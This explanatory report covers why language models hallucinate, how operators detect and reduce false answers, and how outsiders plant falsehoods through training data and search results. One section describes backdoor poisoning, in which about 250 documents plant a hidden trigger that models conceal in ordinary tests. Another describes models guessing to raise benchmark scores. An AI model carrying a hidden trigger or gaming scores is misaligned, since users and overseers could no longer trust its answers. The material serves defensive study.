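If the training data lacks a person's birthday, there are 364 false dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The model can label dates as true or false no better than chance, so err_iiv is about 0.5 and the error rate is at least 1 − 2/364 − δ, or about 99% if δ is close to zero. The model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but its probabilities would no longer match text in which people state birthdays.

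The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data gives an estimate of how many are missing from it. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears so often. The details of a company's contracts are more like an obscure person's birthday, which rarely appears. Training with differential privacy makes the problem worse, as Ramesh and colleagues found, since it weakens the influence of each mention.

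Some errors have causes other than rare facts. DeepSeek-V3 probably miscounted the Ds because models process text as tokens, not letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training data.

### Why scoring rewards guessing

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive this stage because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

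*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer, but it scores slightly lower on accuracy.

The researchers propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the question. Let t be the confidence that the test requires. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability c of being right, its expected score for answering is

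c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when c is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but the formula and the 2026 paper both give 3.) With a confidence of 0.6, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. With a confidence of 0.9, it is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so the model should answer. Ordinary scoring would favor answering in both cases.

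*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also tested a simple safeguard on SimpleQA. Each model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. The table shows the results under ordinary scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, so rounding may put them off by a percentage point.

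| Model | Correct, no safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Correct, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. But it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who judged it only by accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty.

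Stating the rule did not by itself make the models cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

### Objections to the argument

Abbott, in *Why language models hallucinate*, objects that OpenAI's account confuses producing fluent language with producing valid statements. The objection has some merit, because the proof deals with truth only by assuming that all the training text is valid. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, had no notion of truth. A "fact" was anything that could occur in the documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it wrote a true sentence that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 version avoids this problem by defining errors separately, but it explains only why a model departs from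 a true text and doesn't explain how it could recognise truth.

Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that fundamental limits guarantee some hallucination and that scoring only adds to it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, holds that hallucination is avoidable because models can abstain. Both can be right. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up a fixed set of answers, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise responds "I don't know". It would never hallucinate but would be much less useful than a chatbot.

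Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, argues that measuring uncertainty could make AI much more expensive to run, and that users might leave if ChatGPT declined even 30% of their questions, according to Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*. This objection applies more to consumer chatbots than to models used in banks or hospitals, where one wrong answer can do more harm than many unanswered questions.

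Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, and that some errors do more harm than others. A wrong weight limit for a lift, for example, is worse than a wrong acronym. Their experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard, but it doesn't measure how much of today's hallucination results from scoring. Some scoring has begun to change. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, now bases 10% of its main index on accuracy in a knowledge test and 5% on avoiding hallucination in the same test.

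### Retrieval with citations

Retrieval puts relevant text into the context, so the model depends less on its weights for rare facts. It also helps with facts newer than the training data. Citations let the reader check an answer, but they don't guarantee that it is correct.

*HalluHard* (2026) tests models in difficult conversations on four subjects, with and without web search. The table shows hallucination rates.

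| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and helped both models greatly with research and medical questions, but with search GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases and Claude did slightly worse on coding. Kalai and colleagues note that ordinary scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful, and that search may not prevent mistakes such as miscounting letters.

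A model can also misreport the pages it finds. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) studied the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. The researchers ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026, and 7,583 of them produced a summary. They compared 98,020 claims from the summaries with the pages Google cited, and found that the pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. The pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims and contradicted 2.7%, and for another 1.4% they disagreed with each other.

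The true rate is probably lower, because the researchers did not read cited social media posts or videos. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some pages, such as weather forecasts, had also changed by the time the researchers saved them.

Unsupported claims clustered in particular summaries. 41.9% of summaries had none, compared with the roughly 22% expected if errors had been spread evenly across summaries of about 13 claims each. The credibility of the sources had little to do with how faithfully the summaries reported them. A company that limits its assistant to approved documents should therefore still check what the assistant writes about them.

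An answer can also mislead by leaving something out. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) cites an audit of Google's summaries on pregnancy and baby care, the vast majority of which omitted basic medical safeguards. Such a summary can mislead even if every sentence has a sound citation. Citations also do not help when the source itself is false.

### Groundedness checks

A groundedness check compares an answer with its sources before the user sees the answer. Most of these checks resemble FactScore, a measure that Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023 to grade biographies written by language models. FactScore splits a text into short claims with one fact each, then calculates the share supported by a trusted source, such as Wikipedia. The version of ChatGPT they tested scored 58%.

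A guardrail based on this idea works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims and replaces pronouns with names, so that each claim makes sense alone. "Customers can return shoes within 30 days, and the refund takes a week" becomes two claims.
2. The software finds the passages in the sources that bear on each claim.
3. A model labels each claim as supported or unsupported, and the software calculates a score for the answer.
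4. If the score is too low, the software blocks the answer, or has the main model remove or rewrite the unsupported claims and then checks the result.

If the sources support three of an answer's four claims, the answer's score is 0.75. An operator who requires only 0.7 would let it through, even if the fourth claim misstates a customer's refund. For prices, doses or deadlines, it is safer to require support for every claim.

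Xu and colleagues used a more detailed version of the third step. Their checker distinguishes between claims that the sources support directly, support more vaguely, contradict, disagree about, or don't mention. One Google summary described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. A search for shared keywords would probably have missed this error.

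Two people reviewed 100 of the checker's verdicts and agreed with 98, including all 60 that found a claim unsupported. After adjusting for how common each label was, the researchers estimated the checker's accuracy at 95.6%. The step that split answers into claims was weaker. Almost all of the extracted claims were sound, but the software missed about 17% of the facts in the answers, which therefore went unchecked.

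This accuracy may not hold for other material, since the automated scoring that Ramesh and colleagues used was much less reliable. Small error rates also add up in long answers. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of supported claims, it will flag at least one claim in about 23% of flawless answers with 13 claims. When a flag is wrong, rewriting the sentence is less disruptive than blocking the whole answer.

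### Semantic entropy

A groundedness check needs a source. Without one, the software can ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that a model without enough knowledge tends to give arbitrary answers that conflict across attempts, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Kalai's birthday.

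Wording also varies when the meaning stays the same. "Paris" and "It's the French capital" should count as one answer to a question about where a meeting took place. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues dealt with this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Their method puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the semantic entropy is

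H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose a model answers the same question ten times, and the answers form groups of 7, 2 and 1 when sorted by meaning. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30, the highest possible value, if each had a different meaning. The operator can set an entropy threshold above which the assistant warns the user or declines to answer.

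Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for separating wrong answers from right ones, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning. Random guessing would score 0.5. The method is far from perfect, and the models in that study are now old. It also multiplies the computation needed for each answer, so it makes most sense for questions where an error would be serious.

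The main weakness is that a low entropy is not evidence that a statement is true. Ten matching answers have an entropy of 0 even if all of them are wrong, as might happen when a model repeats a popular misconception. The two-answer safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested suggests how often this happens. It let an answer through only when the model judged that its two attempts agreed, yet between 9% and 20% of the questions still received a wrong answer. The share should be lower for everyday questions, because SimpleQA is a difficult test.

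### Abstention

The simplest way to make a model abstain is to tell it to. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested this with 50 questions, some of which the model could not answer from the supplied evidence. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did not hallucinate at all, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo still hallucinated 6% of the time. The test is too small and the models are too old to show how well the instruction would work today.

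Developers can also train models to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that gives a model some credit for "I don't know" as well as for correct answers. Moderate credit for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. Developers can adjust this credit to make a model more or less cautious, but they have to choose one setting for many different uses.

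An operator can make an assistant abstain without relying on the model's judgement. If a search of the company's documents finds nothing relevant, the software can return a fixed "not found" message instead of asking the model for an answer. The assistant is more useful if it then passes the question to a person. Otherwise the employee may ask a public chatbot, which brings back the risk of a leak.

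### Checking against formal rules

Some statements follow from rules that software can apply exactly. Suppose a shop accepts returns only within 30 days and only if the customer has not opened the box. A person writes this as a logical rule:

refund → (days ≤ 30) and (not opened)

A customer asks about headphones they bought 12 days ago and have opened, and the assistant promises a refund. A language model translates the exchange into values: refund is true, days is 12 and opened is true. A program called a solver then finds that these values break the rule. Unlike a groundedness score, this result is not an estimate. It also identifies the condition that failed, so the assistant can correct its answer.

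The guarantee covers only the translated version. If the model misreads the customer and records "opened" as false, the solver will approve a wrong answer. Amazon offers this kind of check in its Bedrock guardrails and in 2025 advertised an accuracy of up to 99%, which is a vendor's best figure. The method can only check statements that the written rules cover, so it suits refunds, insurance cover and leave entitlements much better than a summary of a meeting.

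Models that write code sometimes tell developers to install software packages that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models on about 40,000 outputs each. The models invented between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the package names they mentioned. The best model from 2024 had a rate of 3.59%, so there was little sign of progress. Software can check that each name exists in the public registry before installing anything. However, an outsider can register a name that models often invent and attach malicious code to it, so a list of company-approved packages offers better protection.

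### Hallucination rates in 2026

Published hallucination rates for recent models range from a few per cent to more than half, partly because tests use different formulas. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 questions, answers 850 correctly and 50 wrongly, and declines to answer 100. Its 50 wrong answers are 5% of all the questions, 5.6% of the questions it answered, and 33% of the questions it did not answer correctly. The AA-Omniscience test uses the last of these as its hallucination rate.

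*AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that GPT-5 and Grok 4 each answered 39% of its questions correctly, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. GPT-5 therefore gave a wrong answer to about 49% of all questions and Grok 4 to about 39%. In the latest results from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, while Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy, so the older and newer figures are not directly comparable.

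A model can get a low rate on this test without knowing much. Artificial Analysis earlier listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, at 1%. A model that declined every question would score 0%, so a buyer should also look at accuracy.

*HalluWorld* (2026) compares a model's statements with an artificial world whose exact state the software records, so there is no dispute about what is true. The table includes only the hardest cases from *HalluWorld*.

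| Test | What it measures | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, version 1.1 | Wrong answers among questions not answered correctly | Gemini 4 Carbon 4%, Gemini 4 Argon 4% |
| *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* | Invented names among the software packages mentioned | Claude Haiku 4.5 3.63%, GPT-5.4-mini 5.02% |
| *HalluWorld*, hardest cases | False statements about an artificial world | GPT-5.5 17.1%, Claude Opus 4.6 17.8% |
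| *HalluHard*, with web search | Hallucinations in difficult conversations | Claude Opus 4.5 30.2%, GPT-5.2 Thinking 38.2% |

These figures do not rank the models, because the tests use different questions and most cover different models. Refusals can also reverse a ranking within one test. GPT-5.4-mini invented the largest share of the package names it mentioned, but it had the lowest rate of invented packages per output (2.15%), mainly because it refused 31.5% of the requests.

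Two tests of the same product can also give different results. Oumi, an AI company, found that cited sources supported 67% of the claims in Google's AI Overviews, compared with 89% in the study by Xu and colleagues. Oumi used questions from SimpleQA, which often concern obscure facts, while Xu and colleagues used trending searches, which many web pages cover. The two teams also used different automated checkers. According to TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews*, Google objected that the benchmark Oumi used contains errors.

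A model's answers can become more accurate but less grounded in the sources they link to. TechSpot reports that the summaries' accuracy in Oumi's test rose to 91% with Gemini 3. Yet the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56%, according to The Decoder. Testing only accuracy or only groundedness would miss one of these changes.

Results can also change when someone repeats a question. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures the share of easy questions that models answer correctly every time. The best model scores 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026). A company that asks each test question only once could miss errors that its staff will later encounter. It should repeat its own typical questions with its own documents connected to the model, and count correct,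 wrong and declined answers separately.

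## False information planted in training data and search results

Outsiders can also cause a model to state falsehoods by publishing false text that developers later collect as training data or that an assistant finds during a search. An ordinary false sentence may be enough, even without hidden instructions. An operator can block a deceptive website from searches as soon as someone notices it, but a model may repeat what it learned from the site in training long after the page is gone.

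### Triggers planted in training data

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught the models to write gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger phrase, and to behave normally otherwise.

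The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. This model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the extra text did not weaken the attack. In fine-tuning experiments that used a trigger to make a model comply with harmful requests, the number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their percentage.

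In this experiment, 250 documents taught a model to produce gibberish in response to a trigger, but did not plant a false belief. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, cites the experiment as evidence that 250 documents can compromise a model's answers, which is true only in that narrow sense. Ordinary text does not contradict an invented trigger, whereas a model trained on 250 pages claiming that a vaccine causes an illness will probably also be trained on thousands that deny it. Changing what a model says about a well-known subject should therefore take many more documents, though an obscure subject might take few. The largest model in the experiment was also small by current standards.

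DFRLab says the only remedy for poisoned weights is to retrain the model completely, but a second experiment by Souly and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. They planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. A developer cannot rely on such training, however, because the trigger weakened at varying rates and a model with a hidden trigger behaves normally in ordinary tests.

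### Medical falsehoods and a check against a knowledge graph

In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues planted false medical statements instead of a trigger. According to NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where Eric Oermann leads the research team, they simulated an attack on the Pile, a training dataset. Misinformation in 0.001% of the training data was enough to increase the risk of medical harm. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers increased by 4.8%.

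Poisoning did not lower the models' scores on standard benchmarks, so a hospital that chose a model by those scores could buy a poisoned one without noticing. This is a good reason to check the model's answers while it is in use, as the researchers' guardrail does.

The guardrail uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between terms, such as a drug and a disease it treats. It turns the medical claims in an answer into links of the same form and looks for them in the graph. If an assistant recommends a heart drug for migraine and the graph has no such link, the guardrail flags the answer. The lookup is deterministic and does not use the poisoned model to check claims, so the same check can work with any model. The check ran in near-real time on consumer hardware.

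In the researchers' tests, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and 81.3% of its flags were correct. The share of false alarms would be higher in a hospital where harmful answers were rarer than in the tests. The graph also has to be current, because the check can flag a correct statement about a new treatment if nobody has added the treatment. The method suits medicine because experts have already recorded much of the field in this form, but no comparable database exists for this week's news.

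### State-controlled media and the language of the question

Text can distort a model's answers even if nobody wrote it for that purpose. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues examined how government control of the media affects models through their training data. In CulturaX, a public collection of training text, they found 3.1 million Chinese-language documents that shared wording with media coordinated by the Chinese state. These made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents, about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

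The researchers then trained Llama 2 13B further on state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. According to the researchers' article for general readers, Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the model described China as an autocratic country before the extra training and as a democracy afterwards. This result is closer to planting a belief than the gibberish trigger is, but the researchers caution that recently added documents influence a model more than others. The same number scattered through its original training might have had much less effect.

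Developers of commercial models rarely disclose their training data, so the evidence about those models is indirect. Nine people compared Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China, without knowing which language each answer had come from. They rated the Chinese version as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, the less free the media were, the more models favoured the government in the local language. That result is a correlation, and other differences between languages could contribute to it. The findings held when the analyses were rerun on newer models, including GPT-5.5.

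A favourable answer is not necessarily false. The researchers have no evidence that governments have been trying to influence models, but they expect governments to try in future. A company that operates in several countries should test its assistant separately in each language, since good results in English may not carry over.

### The Pravda network

The pro-Kremlin Pravda network is the best-known case in which outsiders may have deliberately written for models. The French agency Viginum, which monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), it had more than 190 websites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites produce no original reporting and republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

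The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network is meant to shape models' answers. It has looked for the network's articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train models on. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

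That is a steep rise, but each monthly release of Common Crawl contains roughly 2 billion pages, and developers filter the archive before they use it. DFRLab tried to get Llama 3.1 405B to complete articles from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages, and the model reproduced none of them. It did complete, almost word for word, an article by the state broadcaster RT about alleged American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. DFRLab could not usefully test Pravda's own articles, because the network published most of them after the model's training data ended.

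The evidence that the network affects answers comes mainly from chatbots that search the web. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten chatbots repeated false claims from the network in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises that report for withholding its full list of questions, using obscure ones and counting as repetitions some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In its own test of four chatbots, only 21 of 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Another NewsGuard audit, *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots*, found that chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time, but that includes answers in which a chatbot declined to respond.

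*LLMs grooming or data voids?* offers data voids as a different explanation for the errors. A data void is a subject on which few reliable pages exist, so a search returns whatever else is available. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, only four of which used the links to support a false claim. All 34 came from narrow questions that closely matched stories on the network, and none from questions about broad falsehoods that reputable media had already debunked.

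This is good evidence that voids determine when the network's pages appear. It is weaker evidence about the network's purpose, because a competent propagandist would also fill voids. Lawfare describes how a story that has spread through enough fringe outlets can enter search results in this way. The experiment also reveals little about training, because it took place in April 2025, when Common Crawl had only recently begun to collect many of the network's articles. An operator does not need to settle the dispute, since blocking the sites from searches and refusing to answer from poor sources help in either case.

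### How often chatbots repeat false claims

NewsGuard has tested leading chatbots regularly since 2024. It takes false claims spreading online and writes several questions about each one. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, some questions are neutral, some assume the claim is true, and some imitate a person trying to get round the chatbot's safeguards to produce disinformation. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares the results for August 2024 and August 2025, and its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) gives a later figure.

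*Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, July 2026) reports a NewsGuard test of ten pro-China claims in English and Mandarin. Its main figures exclude the questions written to get around safeguards.

The same month, the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to test six chatbots on 15 false claims spread by China, Iran and Russia. They asked each chatbot one neutral and one leading question about each claim, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. They counted an answer as a rebuttal only if it was accurate from the start, analysed the claim correctly and reached the right conclusion.

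Starting in February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models neutral questions about false claims and fake images, just before it published its own articles on those claims and images.

| Test | Chatbots | Claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2024 | 10 | False claims in the news | 18% repeated the claim, 31% declined to answer |
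| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 4 | Claims spread by the Pravda network | 5% supported the claim |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 10 | False claims in the news | 35% repeated the claim, none declined |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 11 | 10 false claims in the news | More than 28% repeated the claim |
| Lin and Blachez, July 2026 | 11 | 10 pro-China claims | 24% repeated the claim in English, 33% in Mandarin |
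| NPR, July 2026 | 6 | 15 claims spread by China, Iran and Russia | About 75% rebutted the claim |
| Full Fact, 2026 | ChatGPT, Grok, several Gemini models | Claims it was about to check | 39 major errors in five months |

NewsGuard attributes the rise between 2024 and 2025 to web search. Chatbots that had declined many questions about the news began to answer all of them, sometimes from unreliable pages. But rebuttals also increased, from 51% of the claims in 2024 to 65% in 2025, assuming every answer in NewsGuard's audits was a repetition, a refusal or a rebuttal. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% (18 of 69) to 35%, so they got worse by this measure, but by much less than the doubling suggests.

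NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. In this comparison, a chatbot failed only if it did not challenge the false claim at all, and a search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the claim uncritically. The chatbots failed less often, although this standard was generous to search engines. One sound link was enough for a search engine to pass, even if a reader might have clicked on a false one.

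The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries rebutted most of the claims, while Microsoft Bing's failed to rebut most of them, although Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions. A company should therefore not assume that a supplier's search product performs as well as its chatbot.

### Why the rates differ

The audit results may depend more on which claims are tested than on which chatbots are. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) puts the share of false answers at 20%, and a month later it was 35%. The chatbots are unlikely to have become so much worse in a few weeks. Each audit uses a small set of claims, so a few that are hard to check can change the result considerably. The January 2026 figure of 28% therefore does not show that chatbots had improved since August.

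Chatbots have more trouble with claims about places that get less news coverage. In the test by Lin and Blachez, chatbots gave false answers to 35% of questions about Taiwan and 20% of questions about the West. They suggest that Chinese state media dominate the search results because few international outlets cover local news in Taiwan. Three of the chatbots, ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi, made more errors in English than in Mandarin. The test also included Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, which were already old.

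The two tests also differed in timing. The claims NPR tested had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so people had had months to debunk some of them. Full Fact asked its questions just before it published a fact-check, when there may have been less reliable text to find. The 39 errors Full Fact found are a count, not a rate, so they do not show that the chatbots did worse than in NPR's test.

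The wording of a question can also cause a chatbot to give a false answer. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), which describes an audit of six chatbots, reports that flawed questions made their answers about the news much less reliable. Chatbots do sometimes correct a false premise, as all six that NPR tested did when it asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. NewsGuard also writes questions to get round safeguards. Users who ask for a falsehood are not deceived by it, so an average that includes these questions overstates how often ordinary readers receive false answers.

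Finally, testers have to decide how to score mixed answers. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it, then added in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count this caveat as a rebuttal, which is reasonable because many readers would have stopped before reaching it.

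Google objected to this scoring, saying that many answers counted as failures gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. The second objection is fair, because all these tests use claims that the testers already know to be false. A rate of 25% therefore does not mean that a quarter of all answers about the news are wrong. The first objection is weaker for Google's search summaries, because NPR found that AI summaries seldom gave mixed answers of this kind.

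NewsGuard's figures also need some caution because the company has a commercial interest in alarming results. It takes its test claims from its own proprietary database of false claims, and AI companies could use such data and its ratings to reduce the errors it reports. NewsGuard supplied the claims and fact-checks for NPR's test too, though NPR scored the answers. The two organisations' results for July 2026 were similar. Lin and Blachez reported that chatbots repeated false claims in 24% of English answers, while NPR stressed that they had rebutted about three-quarters.

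Some audits measure how often chatbots cite certain sources, rather than how often their answers are false. FDD (2026), a policy think tank in Washington, found that 57% of answers to about 180 questions on three international conflicts cited state-aligned propaganda. It included both Pravda and Al Jazeera, which belongs to Qatar, in that category. A chatbot can cite a state outlet to report what a government claims, or to explain why the claim is wrong.

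Chatbots also perform differently on harder questions about current claims than on everyday civic questions. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a later test in which several chatbots repeatedly answered 22 questions on topics such as voter ID and asylum support. None repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. They were more likely to present outdated rules as current, or to apply rules from one part of the UK to the whole country.

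### Vetting training data

Developers can remove known sources of disinformation before training. The team behind TildeOpen, an open multilingual model, excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. It also filtered Russian-language pages by topic, because Russian law suppresses dissenting views on some subjects and pages on those subjects mostly repeat the state's position.

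A list of forbidden websites misses copies of their articles on other sites. This is especially true of the Pravda network, because its articles come from other outlets. Waight and colleagues found state-coordinated text by comparing sequences of five words, which works even when an ordinary website has republished the text. But removing every match from the training data would leave a model with much less text about Chinese politics, and might make it more likely to guess. A developer could instead add more independent reporting in the same language.

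Vetting is also less likely to catch a small attack, because finding 250 unusual documents among billions is much harder than excluding a network of known websites. NYU Langone notes that an attacker can hide false text in a page's code, where visitors do not see it, so reviewers need to inspect the text the crawler collected. Most companies that deploy a model cannot vet its training data themselves, but they can ask the supplier how it does so and test the model on subjects that matter to them.

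### Ranking and comparing sources

An operator has more control over what an assistant finds when it searches. The software can exclude known disinformation sites and rank the remaining pages by reliability as well as relevance. Suppose it scores each page from 0 to 1 on both and multiplies the two scores. A page that matches the question closely (0.9) but comes from an unreliable site (0.2) gets 0.18. A less exact match (0.6) from a reliable site (0.9) gets 0.54 and ranks higher.

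In a data void, no reliable page exists, so the unreliable one still ranks first. Ranking therefore needs a minimum score below which the assistant does not use a page. With a minimum of 0.3, the assistant in this example would use no page, which is better than repeating the only one available.

Blocklists can have gaps. The French company Mistral told NewsGuard that its chatbot relies on vetted websites and blocks untrustworthy ones, but the chatbot repeated false claims in 38% of its answers across the two languages. It cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in one Mandarin answer for a false story about a petition signed by millions of people in Taiwan. Blocking Xinhua would have prevented this but also made it harder for the chatbot to report what the Chinese government says. The software could instead label Xinhua as state media and require another source for any disputed claim.

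Reliable outlets make mistakes too. In June 2025, several falsely reported that China had sent a mystery cargo plane to Iran, including News.com.au, to which NewsGuard gives a perfect reliability score. Chatbots repeated the claim because it filled the search results. Axios reports that chatbots have also confused established newspapers with Russian imitations, so the software should check a site's exact address and not only its name.

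Comparing several sources helps if they are independent. A hundred Pravda sites that republish one RT article count as one source. The software can group pages with similar wording, count each group once, and then look for the original report. In the case of the French hospitals, a search of *Le Point*'s website could have shown that no such article existed. ChatGPT did something similar with the petition in Taiwan when it wrote that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media, not audited data.

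Searching in more than one language can also add independent sources. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about false claims that only a Turkish page had debunked. He said a chatbot found the page and summarised it in English.

A company's own files need the same care. If anyone can edit the shared pages that an assistant searches, a disgruntled employee or an intruder can change a refund rule or a supplier's bank details. Limiting who can edit these pages makes false information harder to insert, and keeping earlier versions makes it easier to remove.

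### Declining to answer

When the assistant finds only weak sources, it can decline to answer or explain that it could not confirm the claim. The refusals in 2024 prevented some false answers but also left many questions without a rebuttal. Under a more selective rule, the assistant would answer only when several independent, reliable sources agree. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* suggests that search engines could detect data voids and warn the chatbots connected to them.

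The warning should come at the start of the answer. If the assistant describes a false claim at length and adds caveats only at the end, as Meta AI did, readers may remember only the claim. For breaking news, the assistant could also give the time of its latest source, because a question with no reliable answer in the morning may have one by evening.

### Fact-checks that models can use

Publishing accurate information helps fill gaps in what is available and helps every model that finds it. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once the articles enter the training data. They can help sooner through search. Full Fact found that some chatbots corrected their answers within days of its articles, often citing them, while others kept repeating the falsehoods.

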